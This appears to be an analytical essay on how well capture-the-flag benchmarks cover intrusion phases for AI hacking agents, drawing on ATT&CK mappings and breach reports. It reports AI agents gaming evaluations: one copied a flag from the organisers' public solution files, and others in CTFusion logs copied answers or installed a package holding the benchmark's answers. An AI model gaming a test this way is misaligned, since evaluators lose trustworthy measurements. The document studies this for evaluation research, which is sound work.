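# Which phases of an intrusion capture-the-flag tasks test, and which they leave out

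## The phases of an intrusion and what a capture-the-flag task asks for

A capture-the-flag (CTF) task is a contained hacking exercise. The organisers hide a short string, the flag, inside a deliberately vulnerable program, file or machine, and the solver wins by recovering it. People use these tasks to learn and compete, and researchers use them as the most common test of how well AI systems can hack. According to *How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?* (Milner, Shao and colleagues, 2026), the first interactive set for language models was InterCode-CTF, with 100 tasks from a competition for school students. OpenAI's GPT-4 solved 40 of them. Scores have risen a lot since then. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) revisited challenges that people had generally struggled with, even with AI assistance. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding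 agent, running on Claude Sonnet and Opus 4.6, solved each one in under an hour.

If a model solves nearly every CTF task it is given, how much can we conclude about its ability to run an intrusion, from choosing a target to stealing what the attacker wants?

A near-perfect score on capture-the-flag tasks depends on the task set and the budget as well as the model. Milner and colleagues capped each attempt at $3 of model use. Under that cap, six strong models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT 5.5, had a median success rate of only 36% at recovering the flag on Cybench, a widely used benchmark. On three other benchmarks, the medians were between 79% and 87%. The low Cybench figure may partly reflect the set-up, since in at least one run the agent could not reach the target.

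### One intrusion in seven stages

Security specialists mostly describe intrusions with two models. The older is the cyber kill chain, which Hutchins, Cloppert and Amin of the American defence company Lockheed Martin proposed in *Intelligence-Driven Computer Network Defense* to help defenders facing patient, well-funded attackers.

Suppose a foreign intelligence service wants the drawings of a new pump from an engineering firm. In *reconnaissance*, the research and selection of targets, it reads conference programmes and chooses an engineer who is about to give a talk. *Weaponization* means combining malicious code with something that will carry it, here a document that looks like a speaker's form. *Delivery* means sending that document to the firm. (Lockheed Martin's incident team saw email attachments, websites and USB sticks most often as delivery methods between 2004 and 2010.) *Exploitation*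 happens when the engineer opens the form and the attacker's code runs, either through a software flaw or because the engineer allows it to. *Installation* puts a backdoor on the computer so that the service keeps its access. *Command and control* is the channel through which the computer contacts a server on the internet and receives orders from an operator. The *actions on objectives* come last, when the operator finds the drawings, packs them up and moves them out.

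Hutchins and colleagues call this a chain because a failure at any phase stops the whole intrusion. They point out that even an exploit for a previously unknown software flaw gains an attacker nothing if the defenders recognise the server or backdoor from an earlier attempt and block it. CTF scores mostly reward exploitation, but on this model, skill at exploitation does little to help an attacker who fails at another phase.

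An intrusion probably doesn't require all seven steps of the kill chain, although Lockheed Martin's *Enhancing Cybersecurity with Cyber Kill Chain®* still presents them as what an adversary must complete. *On the Potential of LLMs for Offensive Security* (Missotten, Rimmer and colleagues) notes that attackers often prefer the legitimate tools already on a victim's machines and sometimes deploy no malware at all. Such intrusions have little need for weaponization or installation as the chain defines them. The chain also lacks detail about the parts of an intrusion that CTF tasks test most. It has no separate stage for privilege escalation (gaining more rights on a system than the first access gave), and it includes lateral movement (going from one compromised machine or account to others in the same network) in the final stage.

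### The same intrusion in ATT&CK's terms

ATT&CK, a catalogue of observed attacker behaviour, is more fine-grained. MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, maintains it and arranges it by tactic (the goal of a step) and technique (how an attacker carries out the step). MITRE's *Frequently Asked Questions* describes the tactics as unordered and adds that an intrusion may not include all of them, since an attacker's goals change along the way. The table condenses MITRE's definitions from Enterprise, the part of the catalogue that covers company networks.

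| Tactic | What the attacker is trying to do | In the pump case |
|---|---|---|
| Reconnaissance | Gather information for planning | Picks the engineer from a conference programme |
| Resource Development | Establish the means to operate | Rents servers and sets up an email account |
| Initial Access | Get into the network | Gets the engineer to open the form |
| Execution | Run malicious code | Starts the code inside the form |
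| Persistence | Keep the foothold, the first working access | Leaves a backdoor that survives a restart |
| Privilege Escalation | Gain higher permissions | Goes from the engineer's rights to an administrator's |
| Stealth | Hide, or pass for normal behaviour | Works in office hours with the firm's own tools |
| Defense Impairment | Break the tools defenders rely on | Stops a server from keeping logs |
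| Credential Access | Steal account names and passwords | Copies passwords from the engineer's computer |
| Discovery | Learn the environment | Finds out which server holds the drawings |
| Lateral Movement | Move through the environment | Logs in to that server |
| Collection | Gather the data of interest | Picks out the pump drawings |
| Command and Control | Communicate with compromised systems | Sends orders through an outside server |
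| Exfiltration | Steal the data | Moves the drawings out of the network |
| Impact | Manipulate, interrupt or destroy systems and data | Nothing: a spy wants the firm to carry on as before |

Older benchmark papers refer to a tactic called Defense Evasion, which is no longer on this list. MITRE's *Updates* (2026) for April report that version 19 of the catalogue split it into Stealth and Defense Impairment, raising the number of Enterprise tactics from fourteen to fifteen. The October *Updates* (2026), for version 20, also list fifteen. The split is useful here because avoiding detection and disabling defenses are different skills, and studies that use the older list put both under one heading.

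### The formats

Most CTF tasks for AI systems follow the *jeopardy* format, named after the television quiz. The puzzles are unconnected and sorted into categories. Web tasks give the solver a website with security flaws. In binary exploitation, the solver gives a compiled program input that makes it misbehave, and in reverse engineering, the solver works out what a program does without seeing its source code. Cryptography tasks involve weak encryption, and forensics tasks involve finding evidence in files, disk images or recorded network traffic. *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues, 2025) describes jeopardy tasks as measuring the ability to carry out specific tasks in isolated environments. Some involve little of the intrusion lifecycle. A solver can break a cipher in a downloaded file without entering any system, and forensics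 is more a defender's work than an attacker's.

A *boot-to-root* task supplies a whole vulnerable machine. The solver starts with the machine's network address and works up to root, the account with full control. Platforms such as HackTheBox and VulnHub offer these machines. Missotten and colleagues point out that the makers build them to be overtly vulnerable and add explicit hints, which attackers on a real network rarely get.

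In an *attack-defence* contest, teams run copies of the same services, repair their own and attack everyone else's. The organisers replace the flags at intervals, so a team that keeps its access to a rival's machine can collect the new ones too. AI evaluations also use this format, and Milner and colleagues mention attack-and-defence rounds in CAIBench, a collection of more than 10,000 test items of several kinds.

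### Two tasks from start to flag

The Cybench web task back_to_the_past shows how little of the lifecycle a jeopardy puzzle can need. The site's owner has left the folder containing the code's version history open to the public. The intended solution is to download that folder, look through the history, restore an earlier version and read the flag in it. In the terms of the pump case, somebody else has already chosen the target, and the solver does a little reconnaissance and takes the flag without gaining a foothold or running any code on the server. The weakness is real and finding it takes skill, but an intelligence service that had got this far would still have most of its work to do.

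A typical boot-to-root task covers more of an intrusion. The solver probes the machine to see which services it runs, finds one with a known flaw, and exploits the flaw to gain access as an ordinary user, who can often read a first flag. The solver then searches the machine for an insecure setting or a stored password, uses it to gain administrator rights, and reads a second flag that only the administrator can open. These steps involve a narrow form of Reconnaissance, then Initial Access through software, Execution, Discovery, sometimes Credential Access, and Privilege Escalation. The task starts after target selection and ends where the pump thieves would be making sure they kept their access and looking for the server with the drawings.

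Milner and colleagues sorted the recorded steps of AI agents on 240 tasks by the phases of a standard for penetration testing (authorised attacks that test a client's defences). The tasks came from Cybench, InterCode-CTF, a HackTheBox set and a small benchmark called CTFTiny. Reconnaissance took 52% of the steps, the analysis of vulnerabilities 19% and exploitation 15%. Post-exploitation, everything an attacker does once inside, took less than 2%, and four fifths of that was reading the captured flag. The most common reconnaissance technique was probing a live service, which is very different from choosing a firm and an employee to approach.

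### What a flag verifies

A correct flag shows that the solver has the right string. It is usually fair to infer that an attack produced it, and Milner and colleagues checked how often that inference holds. They reconstructed 1,435 attempts by the six models and looked at whether an attack on the target preceded each recovered flag. Of the 1,056 recovered flags, 72.9% followed an executed attack. For another 10.9%, the model had worked out the answer through reasoning that human reviewers accepted. The remaining 16.2% had neither kind of support.

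On the task back_to_the_past, an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 could not reach the target, so it found a written solution in the organisers' public code repository and copied the flag from it. A scorer that compares strings counts this as a solve. Such lookups were rare. Recall from training and outside lookup together accounted for 17 of the unsupported flags, while in 151 cases the flag was somewhere the agent could read it.

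When Milner and colleagues credited only flags obtained through an executed attack, every model's score fell, by between 17.4% and 22.6%. This rule is somewhat harsh, because it gives no credit for a reverse-engineering task that all six models solved by a derivation the reviewers accepted. Two AI judges, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT 5.6 Sol, classified the flags, and one of them was also a contestant. But security researchers who rejudged a sample of 92 cases without seeing the verdicts agreed on 93.5% of the genuine solves and 86.7% of the flags without a demonstrated attack, so the overall result looks sound.

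Even when a solver gets the flag through a real attack, the flag does not show how many alarms the attack would have set off, whether the access would have lasted until the next morning, or whether the solver could have told a valuable file from a worthless one.

### Why the tasks stop where they do

The format has good reasons behind it, mainly that answers are easy to check. A program can compare two strings thousands of times a day without a dispute. *FrontierCyber*, from Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks, calls controlled benchmarks essential because they are repeatable, scoped and objectively assessed, though it also finds them less informative once models pass most of them. Concealment is harder to grade, since somebody has to supply a defender and decide what counts as being noticed. But ease of checking only partly explains why the tasks stop early, because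 a program can also check whether a backdoor survived a restart or a file arrived at an outside server.

Attacks that rely on deceiving people are harder to include. Most of these tasks run in a container, a sealed software environment with no employees to deceive, and Missotten and colleagues list phishing among the entry routes that testers find difficult to simulate reliably. A designer can add an employee played by a script or another model, but the score then depends on how gullible the designer made that employee.

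The short length of a run also makes the later phases hard to test. A run lasts minutes or hours and ends when the solver submits the flag. Nobody restarts the machine or changes a password during the run, so the solver gains nothing from establishing persistence. Missotten and colleagues add that campaigns lasting months are difficult to reproduce, and that chance in both the agent and the environment can lead to very different outcomes in two runs of the same test. Short tasks also provide more data, because forty separate puzzles give forty results, while a model that fails at the start of a long scenario is never tested on the later steps.

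CTF tasks also don't test whether an intruder can avoid detection. In the pump case, a clumsy network scan could warn the firm, and the intelligence service could lose its access. In a CTF, nobody is monitoring the container, and a solver that tries a thousand passwords scores the same as one that tries the right one first. It therefore makes sense for a solver to be noisy, so a noisy CTF record is weak evidence that a model could not have been quiet.

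Some of these omissions follow from the format, and others are only habit. A CTF task that runs in a sealed environment, is checked automatically and ends at the flag cannot include a real person to deceive or months of real time. It also cannot fully test an attacker's judgement about what to take, because the solver knows to look for a flag and to stop on finding it, even if the designer hides it among the pump drawings.

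Designers could test other phases of an intrusion by restarting the machine halfway through, adding a monitor that ends the run when it raises an alarm, or placing the flag on a second computer behind the first. Attack-defence contests already reward lasting access, and evaluators have written flag tasks that test evasion. Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* (2026) reports that other groups are building benchmarks around more realistic operations, after earlier benchmarks concentrated on isolated tasks such as predictable, staged challenges.

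Testers usually call a task with several connected machines a cyber range rather than a CTF task. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports results for CTF challenges separately from those for multi-step attack simulations. The claim that CTF tasks omit lateral movement is therefore partly true by definition. This doesn't apply to the claim that they omit persistence, because testing persistence needs only one machine and a restart.

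## Which phases the benchmarks cover: counts against the ATT&CK catalogue

Persistence would take little effort to test. To find out how often benchmarks test it and the other late phases, researchers can label each task with the ATT&CK tactics it exercises and count the labels. Missotten and colleagues did this for six benchmarks in a paper they presented at a workshop in December 2025. They used the older list of fourteen tactics, in which Defense Evasion is still one entry.

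### The six benchmarks

NYU CTF Bench is a jeopardy collection. According to *CyberEvolver* (2026), it contains 200 challenges from the 2017 to 2023 rounds of the CSAW competition, of which 192 still start. AI-Pentest-Benchmark uses boot-to-root machines and divides the work on each into subtasks. Anurin and colleagues wrote the 15 small flag tasks in *Catastrophic Cyber Capabilities Benchmark (3CB)* (2024) and tried to spread them across the whole ATT&CK catalogue.

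The other three benchmarks involve connected machines. One is a small network for testing an attack agent called AutoAttacker. GoAD, short for Game of Active Directory, imitates a company's Windows network. MHBench has ten simulated networks with 25 to 50 machines each.

For five of the six benchmarks, Missotten and colleagues relied on what the developers had written about techniques, tactics or similar concepts. MHBench's developers had published neither labels nor code, so Missotten and colleagues labelled it themselves from the descriptions of its networks. Because different groups made these judgements, a gap of a few points between two benchmarks may only reflect different labelling habits.

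It is safer to read the figures as shares of the labels, because each benchmark's figures add up to 100 even though one task can carry several labels. Missotten and colleagues describe them as proportions of tasks. The last two rows of the table are their grouped totals.

| Tactic (% of labels) | AI-Pentest-Benchmark | NYU CTF Bench | 3CB | AutoAttacker | GoAD | MHBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
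| Reconnaissance | 47 | 0 | 6 | 6 | 10 | 11 |
| Resource Development | 1 | 0 | 0 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Initial Access | 21 | 7 | 7 | 17 | 0 | 6 |
| Execution | 9 | 19 | 7 | 11 | 0 | 3 |
| Persistence | 0 | 11 | 7 | 11 | 0 | 0 |
| Privilege Escalation | 15 | 12 | 13 | 11 | 0 | 21 |
| Defense Evasion | 0 | 23 | 13 | 11 | 0 | 0 |
| Credential Access | 7 | 16 | 7 | 11 | 40 | 7 |
| Discovery | 0 | 6 | 7 | 6 | 40 | 21 |
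| Lateral Movement | 0 | 0 | 7 | 6 | 10 | 11 |
| Collection | 0 | 2 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Command and Control | 0 | 3 | 7 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Exfiltration | 0 | 0 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 9 |
| Impact | 0 | 1 | 7 | 5 | 0 | 1 |
| *Initial compromise* | 69 | 7 | 13 | 28 | 10 | 17 |
| *Post-compromise* | 15 | 25 | 33 | 28 | 10 | 42 |

Initial compromise here means Reconnaissance, Resource Development and Initial Access. Post-compromise means Persistence, Privilege Escalation, Lateral Movement and Collection, since an attacker needs a foothold for each. Missotten and colleagues leave the remaining seven tactics out of both groups because these usually begin around the moment of compromise and can recur at any time.

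The grouped post-compromise totals can be misleading. GoAD's total is only 10%, although 80% of its labels are for exploring a company network and stealing passwords there. The group also excludes Exfiltration, which requires a foothold. AI-Pentest-Benchmark's 15% consists entirely of Privilege Escalation, which CTF tasks do test.

In the pump case, the intelligence service has a compromised laptop and wants the drawings. Besides Privilege Escalation, Credential Access and Discovery, it still needs Persistence, Lateral Movement, Collection, Command and Control, Exfiltration and possibly Impact. The combined share of labels for these last six tactics is a better measure for this question than the previous sum. It is 0% in AI-Pentest-Benchmark, 10% in GoAD, 17% in NYU CTF Bench, 22% in AutoAttacker, 31% in MHBench and 40% in 3CB. The 17% for NYU CTF Bench is mostly an artefact of the labelling.

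Adding machines to a benchmark doesn't automatically add the missing phases. MHBench has the largest share of any benchmark for Exfiltration and for Lateral Movement, but nothing for Persistence or Command and Control.

### Exploitation and privilege escalation

ATT&CK has no tactic called exploitation. Breaking into a web server through a flaw is Initial Access, using a flaw to run code is Execution, and using one to gain more rights is Privilege Escalation. The table alone therefore can't show whether CTF tasks concentrate on exploiting flaws and then escalating privileges, as people often say.

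The techniques underneath the tactics are more informative. Shao, Xi and colleagues (2025), in *CRAKEN*, a paper about an AI agent that consults write-ups of old CTF challenges while it works, list the ATT&CK techniques that NYU CTF Bench requires. There are 211 labels, spread over 45 techniques. Four of the techniques are explicitly about exploiting a flaw:

- Exploitation for Client Execution, on 36 challenges
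- Exploit Public-Facing Application, on 17
- Exploitation for Credential Access, on 6
- Exploitation for Privilege Escalation, on 2

That makes 61 labels, or 29% of the total. Another 24 challenges are labelled Hijack Execution Flow, which in this benchmark probably also means exploiting a flaw. Including them brings the share to 40%, so exploitation is the largest activity in the set but makes up less than half of it. Privilege escalation in the ordinary sense appears in only two challenges.

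Much of the rest involves secrets. Sixteen challenges involve unprotected credentials, eleven involve brute-force guessing, and nine involve weak encryption. This fits the puzzle categories that *D-CIPHER* (Udeshi, Shao and colleagues, 2025) gives for the same benchmark. Of the benchmark's 200 challenges, over half are in cryptography (53) or reverse engineering (51), compared with 38 in binary exploitation and 19 in web security.

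Boot-to-root machines have a different profile. In AI-Pentest-Benchmark, Privilege Escalation accounts for 15% of subtasks and Initial Access for 21%, but Reconnaissance accounts for 47%, more than Initial Access, Execution and Privilege Escalation combined. The usual claim that capture-the-flag tasks test exploitation and privilege escalation is therefore about half right for each format. Jeopardy sets test exploitation, along with a lot of code-breaking and almost no privilege escalation. Boot-to-root sets test both skills but devote more subtasks to looking for a way in.

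The contrast in Reconnaissance depends partly on what is counted. NYU CTF Bench scores 0%, yet reconnaissance took about half of the agents' steps in Milner and colleagues' study, which included jeopardy puzzles. Labelling a whole puzzle by the technique that solves it leaves out the scans and other reconnaissance steps that subtask labels would include.

Two of NYU CTF Bench's three zeros of interest are also rounded down. The *CRAKEN* list has one challenge that requires searching public websites and one that requires exfiltration over an alternative protocol, but none for Lateral Movement.

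The technique list also shows that NYU CTF Bench includes no phishing, which can't be seen in the table of tactics. ATT&CK files both exploiting a web server and deceiving an employee under Initial Access, so a benchmark can cover that tactic without including anyone to deceive. In NYU CTF Bench, 17 challenges exploit a public-facing application, one uses a valid account and one uses an external remote service. None of these techniques resembles the method of the service that sent the pump engineer a false speaker's form.

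### How a memory puzzle counts as persistence

NYU CTF Bench gets 11% for Persistence, as much as any benchmark in the table. This is odd because its challenges are unconnected puzzles that end at the flag. Missotten and colleagues suspect that the figure reflects how the mechanics of the challenges were categorised and has little to do with keeping access to a company's network. The technique counts support this explanation.

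Most of the Persistence score comes from the 24 challenges labelled Hijack Execution Flow. MITRE's *Hijack Execution Flow* (2020) defines this technique as interfering with the way an operating system runs programs, for instance by manipulating how it finds the files a program needs. The technique can serve persistence because it can make malicious code run again each time a legitimate program starts. MITRE gives the example of malware that uses it to survive system upgrades.

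Hacking contests use nearly the same words for something else. In a buffer overflow, a program accepts more input than it has room for, and the excess overwrites neighbouring memory. When that memory includes the record of what the program should do next, the solver can divert the program. In one NYU challenge that Udeshi and colleagues describe, the solver diverts it to a function that prints the flag. This hijacks the program's flow of execution, but it leaves nothing on the machine, and restarting the program would undo it.

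The *CRAKEN* table gives only totals, but it is fairly safe to infer that the 24 labels belong to puzzles like this. *NYU CTF Bench* (2024), the paper that introduced the benchmark, describes the binary-exploitation category, which has 38 challenges, as exploiting buffer overflows and similar memory errors.

ATT&CK adds to the error because it can list one technique under several tactics. Y-Security's *T1574 Hijack Execution Flow* (2020) reproduces the May 2022 version of the entry, which lists the technique under Persistence, Privilege Escalation and Defense Evasion. One memory puzzle therefore adds a point to all three tactics.

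The published figures seem to come from counting each of the 211 labels once under every tactic that the older catalogue gave for its technique. That method gives a total of roughly 278, and the resulting percentages match the NYU column to within about a point. Persistence gets 30 of the 278, and 24 of those are Hijack Execution Flow. The same technique adds 24 each to Privilege Escalation and Defense Evasion, so one ambiguous name accounts for about a quarter of the column.

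MITRE has since changed the entry, which now appears only under Stealth and Execution, though its text still mentions persistence as a purpose. Updating this one entry in the same tally, with the puzzles unchanged, would lower the benchmark's share for Persistence from 11% to about 2% and for Privilege Escalation from 12% to about 4%, and raise Execution from 19% to about 30%. These figures are rough because MITRE may have moved other techniques too, but they bring the column much closer to what the puzzles involve.

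The 23% for Defense Evasion should be treated with similar caution. Missotten and colleagues take it more or less at face value and remark that such techniques require greater maturity. But besides the 24 memory puzzles, the figure includes challenges about weakened encryption and decoding data, and Shao and colleagues mention the decoding technique among those for cryptography and web puzzles. An intruder who unpacks disguised malware on a victim's computer is evading a virus scanner, but a contestant who decodes a file on their own machine isn't evading anyone. Taken literally, the table implies that this jeopardy set tests stealth more than anything else, though none of its challenges includes a defender.

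### Breadth with one target at a time

3CB shows that flag tasks can test phases beyond privilege escalation. Each of its 15 challenges runs in a sealed environment, is built around one ATT&CK technique, and ends with a flag. Anurin and colleagues describe the set as covering every category in the catalogue, but their own list of challenges has none for Resource Development, so it covers thirteen of the fourteen tactics. That is still far more than the other benchmarks in the table cover.

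In the exfiltration challenge, the agent has to copy a large file over a slow connection and compute a checksum that is correct only if the whole file has arrived. The checksum is the flag, so scoring requires no human judgement. In the persistence challenge, the agent installs its own login key on the target machine, uses it to connect and reads a file. In the Impact challenge, the agent alters a website as instructed, and a hidden service then returns the flag. Anurin and colleagues also include a phishing task, with a simulated target that opens every link it receives by email.

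Models could already do most of this in 2024. *LLM agents security duality* (2026), a survey of AI agents in cybersecurity, reports a best result on 3CB of 73%, by OpenAI's GPT-4o. A current model would probably do better, but a high score on 3CB doesn't mean that a model could carry out nearly all of an intrusion.

3CB has few challenges per phase. A share of 6% or 7% in its column represents one challenge, and 13% represents two. A model's result on Persistence, for example, depends on whether it can place one kind of key on one kind of machine. The version of ATT&CK that Anurin and colleagues used contained 202 techniques and 435 sub-techniques, and they invite others to extend the benchmark towards all 637.

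The challenges also remove most of what makes the later phases hard. In the persistence task, nobody restarts the machine or looks for unfamiliar keys, and the agent can use its new access immediately. The lateral-movement task gives the agent an open connection from one machine to another to take over, so it doesn't have to work out where to go or how to reach the first machine. The phishing target clicks on everything. These simplifications aren't flaws given 3CB's purpose, which is to test whether a model knows a technique.

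Nothing carries over between tasks in 3CB either, because its software resets the environment after every attempt. Missotten and colleagues put the benchmark at about one target machine per scenario. They find that this tests particular techniques thoroughly but favours separate steps over long chains of dependent steps. In the pump case, the password that the service copies from the engineer's computer is useful only because it opens the server with the drawings. In 3CB, the agent finds a password in one challenge and moves to another machine in a different challenge, where that password has no use.

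### Cybench and the newer benchmarks

Nobody appears to have published an ATT&CK mapping of Cybench, the benchmark most often used alongside NYU CTF Bench. Its puzzle categories are the nearest substitute. Udeshi and colleagues count 40 tasks: 16 in cryptography, 8 in web, 6 in reverse engineering, 4 in forensics, 2 in binary exploitation and 4 miscellaneous. Web and binary exploitation, the categories closest to breaking into a system, make up a quarter of the set. A mapping of Cybench would presumably show counts near zero for the late phases, unless the labelling raised their counts as it did for NYU CTF Bench.

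*Cybersecurity AI Benchmark (CAIBench)* (2025) lists the skills each Cybench task requires, but such labels can be unreliable. For back_to_the_past, the task with the exposed version history, it lists time-based analysis, historical data and pattern recognition, which seem to be guessed from the task's name. The entry for another task, data_siege, mentions the analysis of a remote-access trojan, a program that gives an attacker control of somebody else's computer. A person mapping by keyword might file the task under Command and Control, although the listed skills (network analysis, reverse engineering, decryption) are those of an investigator studying such a program.

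Contestants' published writeups might be a better source of labels, because they describe how someone actually solved the challenge. *Attack lifecycle extraction and mapping from CTF writeups* uses a language model to extract ATT&CK techniques from them. It also lists labels validated by manual annotation as one mark of a good dataset, and that validation would have caught the mislabelled buffer overflows.

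Newer benchmarks more often include an ATT&CK mapping from the start. *From Capabilities to Performance* (2025) chose its penetration-testing subtasks with reference to ATT&CK, to span the phases of an end-to-end attack. *CritBench* (2026) has 81 tasks set in digital electricity substations and maps them to ATT&CK's separate catalogue for industrial control systems. Because that catalogue has different tactics, the results don't fit in the table above. CritBench also links tactics to difficulty, which the table does not. Discovery and collection dominate its easier tiers, while the harder ones contain evasion and impact, where the agent has to manipulate a physical process.

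### What a coverage count leaves open

CritBench's tiers illustrate a general problem with coverage figures. A model could score well on such a benchmark by orienting itself in the network and gathering data, while failing the tasks in which an attacker does damage. The benchmark would cover Impact, but readers would learn very little about that tactic from the overall score. Reporting results by tactic reduces this problem, but each result then rests on fewer challenges. In NYU CTF Bench, 22 of the 45 techniques appear on only one challenge, so the result for each of those is a single pass or fail.

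A solver can also get the flag without using the technique named in a challenge's label. *CTFusion* (2026) compared an AI agent with and without web search on NYU CTF Bench. The agent solved 24.07% of the problems with web access and 12.59% without it. The logs contained 71 attempts at cheating, and in 63 of them the agent copied the flag from an outside source. One agent installed a publicly available package that contained the answers to the entire benchmark. A challenge solved this way still counts towards Execution or Credential Access in any breakdown by technique.

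Mapping a benchmark to ATT&CK doesn't measure how realistic its tasks are. A persistence task gets the same label whether or not it involves an overnight restart and a suspicious administrator. *Benchmarking Practices in LLM-driven Offensive Security* (2025), a review of 19 papers, cautions that CTF-based challenges may not fully represent real penetration testing. Missotten and colleagues accept that even adequate coverage doesn't make a benchmark effective, since the individual tasks may be too simple or unrealistic. They still regard some form of mapping as the minimum needed to compare benchmarks, which seems right. A mapping can show that a phase is missing, as with Lateral Movement in NYU CTF Bench, much more reliably than it can show that a phase is well tested.

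It is hardest to tell from the percentages whether the steps depend on each other, because ten unrelated puzzles and one ten-step intrusion could produce identical columns. Missotten and colleagues would like any test of persistence to include realistic opportunities to move to other machines and pursue an objective, because attackers keep a foothold in order to do these things.

Linking the steps also complicates the counts, however. In 3CB, an agent attempts the exfiltration challenge regardless of how it did on the other fourteen. In a benchmark with a chain of steps, it may have to find the right server and get into it before it can take any data. Exfiltration accounts for 9% of MHBench's labels, but an agent that gets stuck on the first machine is never tested on it.

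## How much the omitted phases matter in real intrusions: incident records

Benchmarks neglect persistence, exfiltration and deception, and how much this matters depends on how often attackers need them. The best evidence comes from records of past intrusions, including two large collections published every year. Their 2026 editions mostly cover 2025 and describe human attackers, some of whom used AI tools.

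The *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* from Verizon, an American telecoms company, pools cases from almost a hundred contributors, including incident-response firms, law enforcement and insurers, and adds incidents that became public. It covers more than 22,000 breaches, which Verizon defines as incidents with a confirmed disclosure of data to an unauthorised party. *M-Trends 2026* draws on more than 500,000 hours of investigations by Mandiant, Google's incident-response business.

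A response firm sees only the cases clients hire it for, presumably the more serious ones at organisations that can afford help. Verizon depends less on any one firm's clients, but its contributors change from year to year, which it acknowledges affects the data. It also expanded its bulk collection of cases from public extortion and espionage campaigns and from ransomware groups' activity. That probably helps explain why ransomware appears in 48% of the breaches Verizon records but only 13% of Mandiant's investigations.

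Neither collection includes intrusions that nobody noticed. The attackers in those cases may have been the best at avoiding detection, so the records probably understate how much stealth matters.

### How attackers got in

The table gives the percentage of cases by route of entry. Verizon's column leaves out employees' errors and insiders' misuse of their access. Mandiant's overall figures cover only cases where investigators could identify the route. A dash means the breakdown doesn't list the route separately.

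| Route of entry | Verizon | Mandiant, all cases | Mandiant, cloud cases | Mandiant, ransomware cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exploiting a software flaw | 31 | 32 | 6 | 27 |
| Stolen or abused credentials | 13 | 9 | 16 | 10 |
| Phishing (email only for Mandiant) | 16 | 6 | 15 | – |
| Live deception, often by phone | 6 | 11 | 23 | – |
| Foothold from another group | – | 10 | – | 30 |
| Compromised third party | – | 5 | 17 | – |
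| Insider | – | 6 | 14 | – |
| Malicious or compromised website | – | 8 | – | 10 |
| Guessing passwords | – | – | – | 20 |

Exploitation is the most common single route in both collections, so CTF tasks test a method real attackers often use. But phishing and live deception together account for 22% of Verizon's cases and 17% of Mandiant's. In Mandiant's cloud cases they account for 38%, over six times the share for exploits.

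*Expanding AI Benchmarks in Cybersecurity Beyond Vulnerability Discovery* (2026), by the security company CrowdStrike, makes a similar point with a larger number, stating that 69% of breaches begin by routes other than exploitation. CrowdStrike got this figure by subtracting Verizon's 31% for exploitation from 100%, so it isn't a separate measurement. Phishing, credential abuse and live deception make up only 35 of those 69 percentage points.

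The 69% also describes only the first step. An attacker who logs in with a stolen password may exploit a flaw an hour later to gain administrator rights, and the case still counts as entry by stolen credentials. The share of intrusions that involve no exploitation must therefore be lower than 69%, though how much lower can't be determined from Verizon's entry figures. Credentials also matter after the first step, since their abuse is the way in for 13% of Verizon's breaches but occurs at some point in 39%.

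The routes are also hard to separate. Verizon's figure for credential abuse fell from 22% to 13% in a year, but it would have been 16% if Verizon had not begun listing live deception separately. Mandiant's category for stolen credentials typically includes cases in which the first sign of trouble is a login with a valid password, and some of those passwords may have been phished from employees months earlier.

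Exploitation rose from 20% to 31% of Verizon's cases in the same year. Some of the increase may come from the expanded bulk collection, because one flaw in a popular product can produce many victims, and each counts as a breach.

Real exploitation also often requires less discovery than a CTF puzzle does. Verizon examined 991 flaws from the US government's list of known exploited vulnerabilities that had shown exploitation activity in the past year. Nearly half were attacked almost every day, and about 80% of those had entered the public vulnerability database before 2024. An attacker using one of these older flaws mainly has to find an unpatched machine. However, attackers were already using the three flaws that Mandiant saw exploited most often before patches existed for them.

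Palo Alto Networks' *Incident Response Report* (2026) finds that misconfigurations or gaps in security coverage materially enabled more than 90% of incidents. The company sells security products, so it has an interest in this conclusion, but the finding is consistent with attackers using weaknesses that defenders could have fixed.

The pump firm would probably count as a manufacturer. For that sector, Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report Executive Summary* (2026) reports exploitation at 38%, phishing at 13%, and espionage as a motive in 15% of breaches. An intelligence service might well have broken in through an unpatched server instead of phishing the engineer.

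### How long intruders stayed unnoticed

Dwell time is the number of days an attacker is inside a network before anyone detects them. Mandiant reported a median of 14 days for 2025, up from 11 the year before. The median was 9 days for ransomware and 122 for espionage. About 42% of all intrusions were detected within a week, while about 12% went undetected for more than six months.

A spy who stays for four months has to keep access through restarts and password changes without attracting attention. CTF tasks rarely test either ability. Dwell time in ransomware cases is harder to interpret because the attackers often end it by revealing themselves. In 44% of Mandiant's ransomware cases, the victim learned of the intrusion from the attacker, usually through a ransom demand or the encryption. A short dwell time therefore doesn't mean the attacker was bad at hiding.

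Even the espionage figure covers only spies who were eventually caught. The executive edition of Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026) gives an average dwell time, the time an intruder goes undetected, of 393 days for cases involving BRICKSTORM, a stealthy backdoor. Companies commonly keep logs for 90 days, so by the time of discovery they often can't establish how the intruder got in. Such cases drop out of the entry shares, which are therefore least informative about the most patient attackers.

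Dwell time also doesn't measure how long an attacker needed. If an attacker breaks in, copies a database that day and never returns, but the firm doesn't notice until 25 days later, the dwell time is 25 days.

### The claim that lateral movement takes 80% of the time

Missotten and colleagues report that attackers spend about 80% of their operational time on lateral movement, citing a 2016 study by the security vendor SmokeScreen. The study is ten years old, and because it is no longer accessible, readers can't check how many intrusions it covered or whether and how SmokeScreen measured attackers' time. The figure is too weak to support any weighting of the phases.

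Missotten and colleagues combine it with two figures from Mandiant. In 2023, attackers first exploited a flaw an average of five days after its patch was released, and in 2024 the median dwell time was 11 days. The researchers conclude that work after the break-in accounts for most of the attackers' labour and most of the elapsed time.

This is plausible for elapsed time, especially in espionage. But the five-day figure measures how quickly exploitation of a new flaw begins, whereas breaking into one firm with a ready-made exploit might take minutes. Dwell time includes nights, weekends and weeks of waiting, so it doesn't show how much labour was involved, and it excludes any research done before the break-in. Time is also a poor guide to difficulty, because an intruder may spend three weeks waiting for an administrator to log in, which takes little skill.

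### What intruders did with their access

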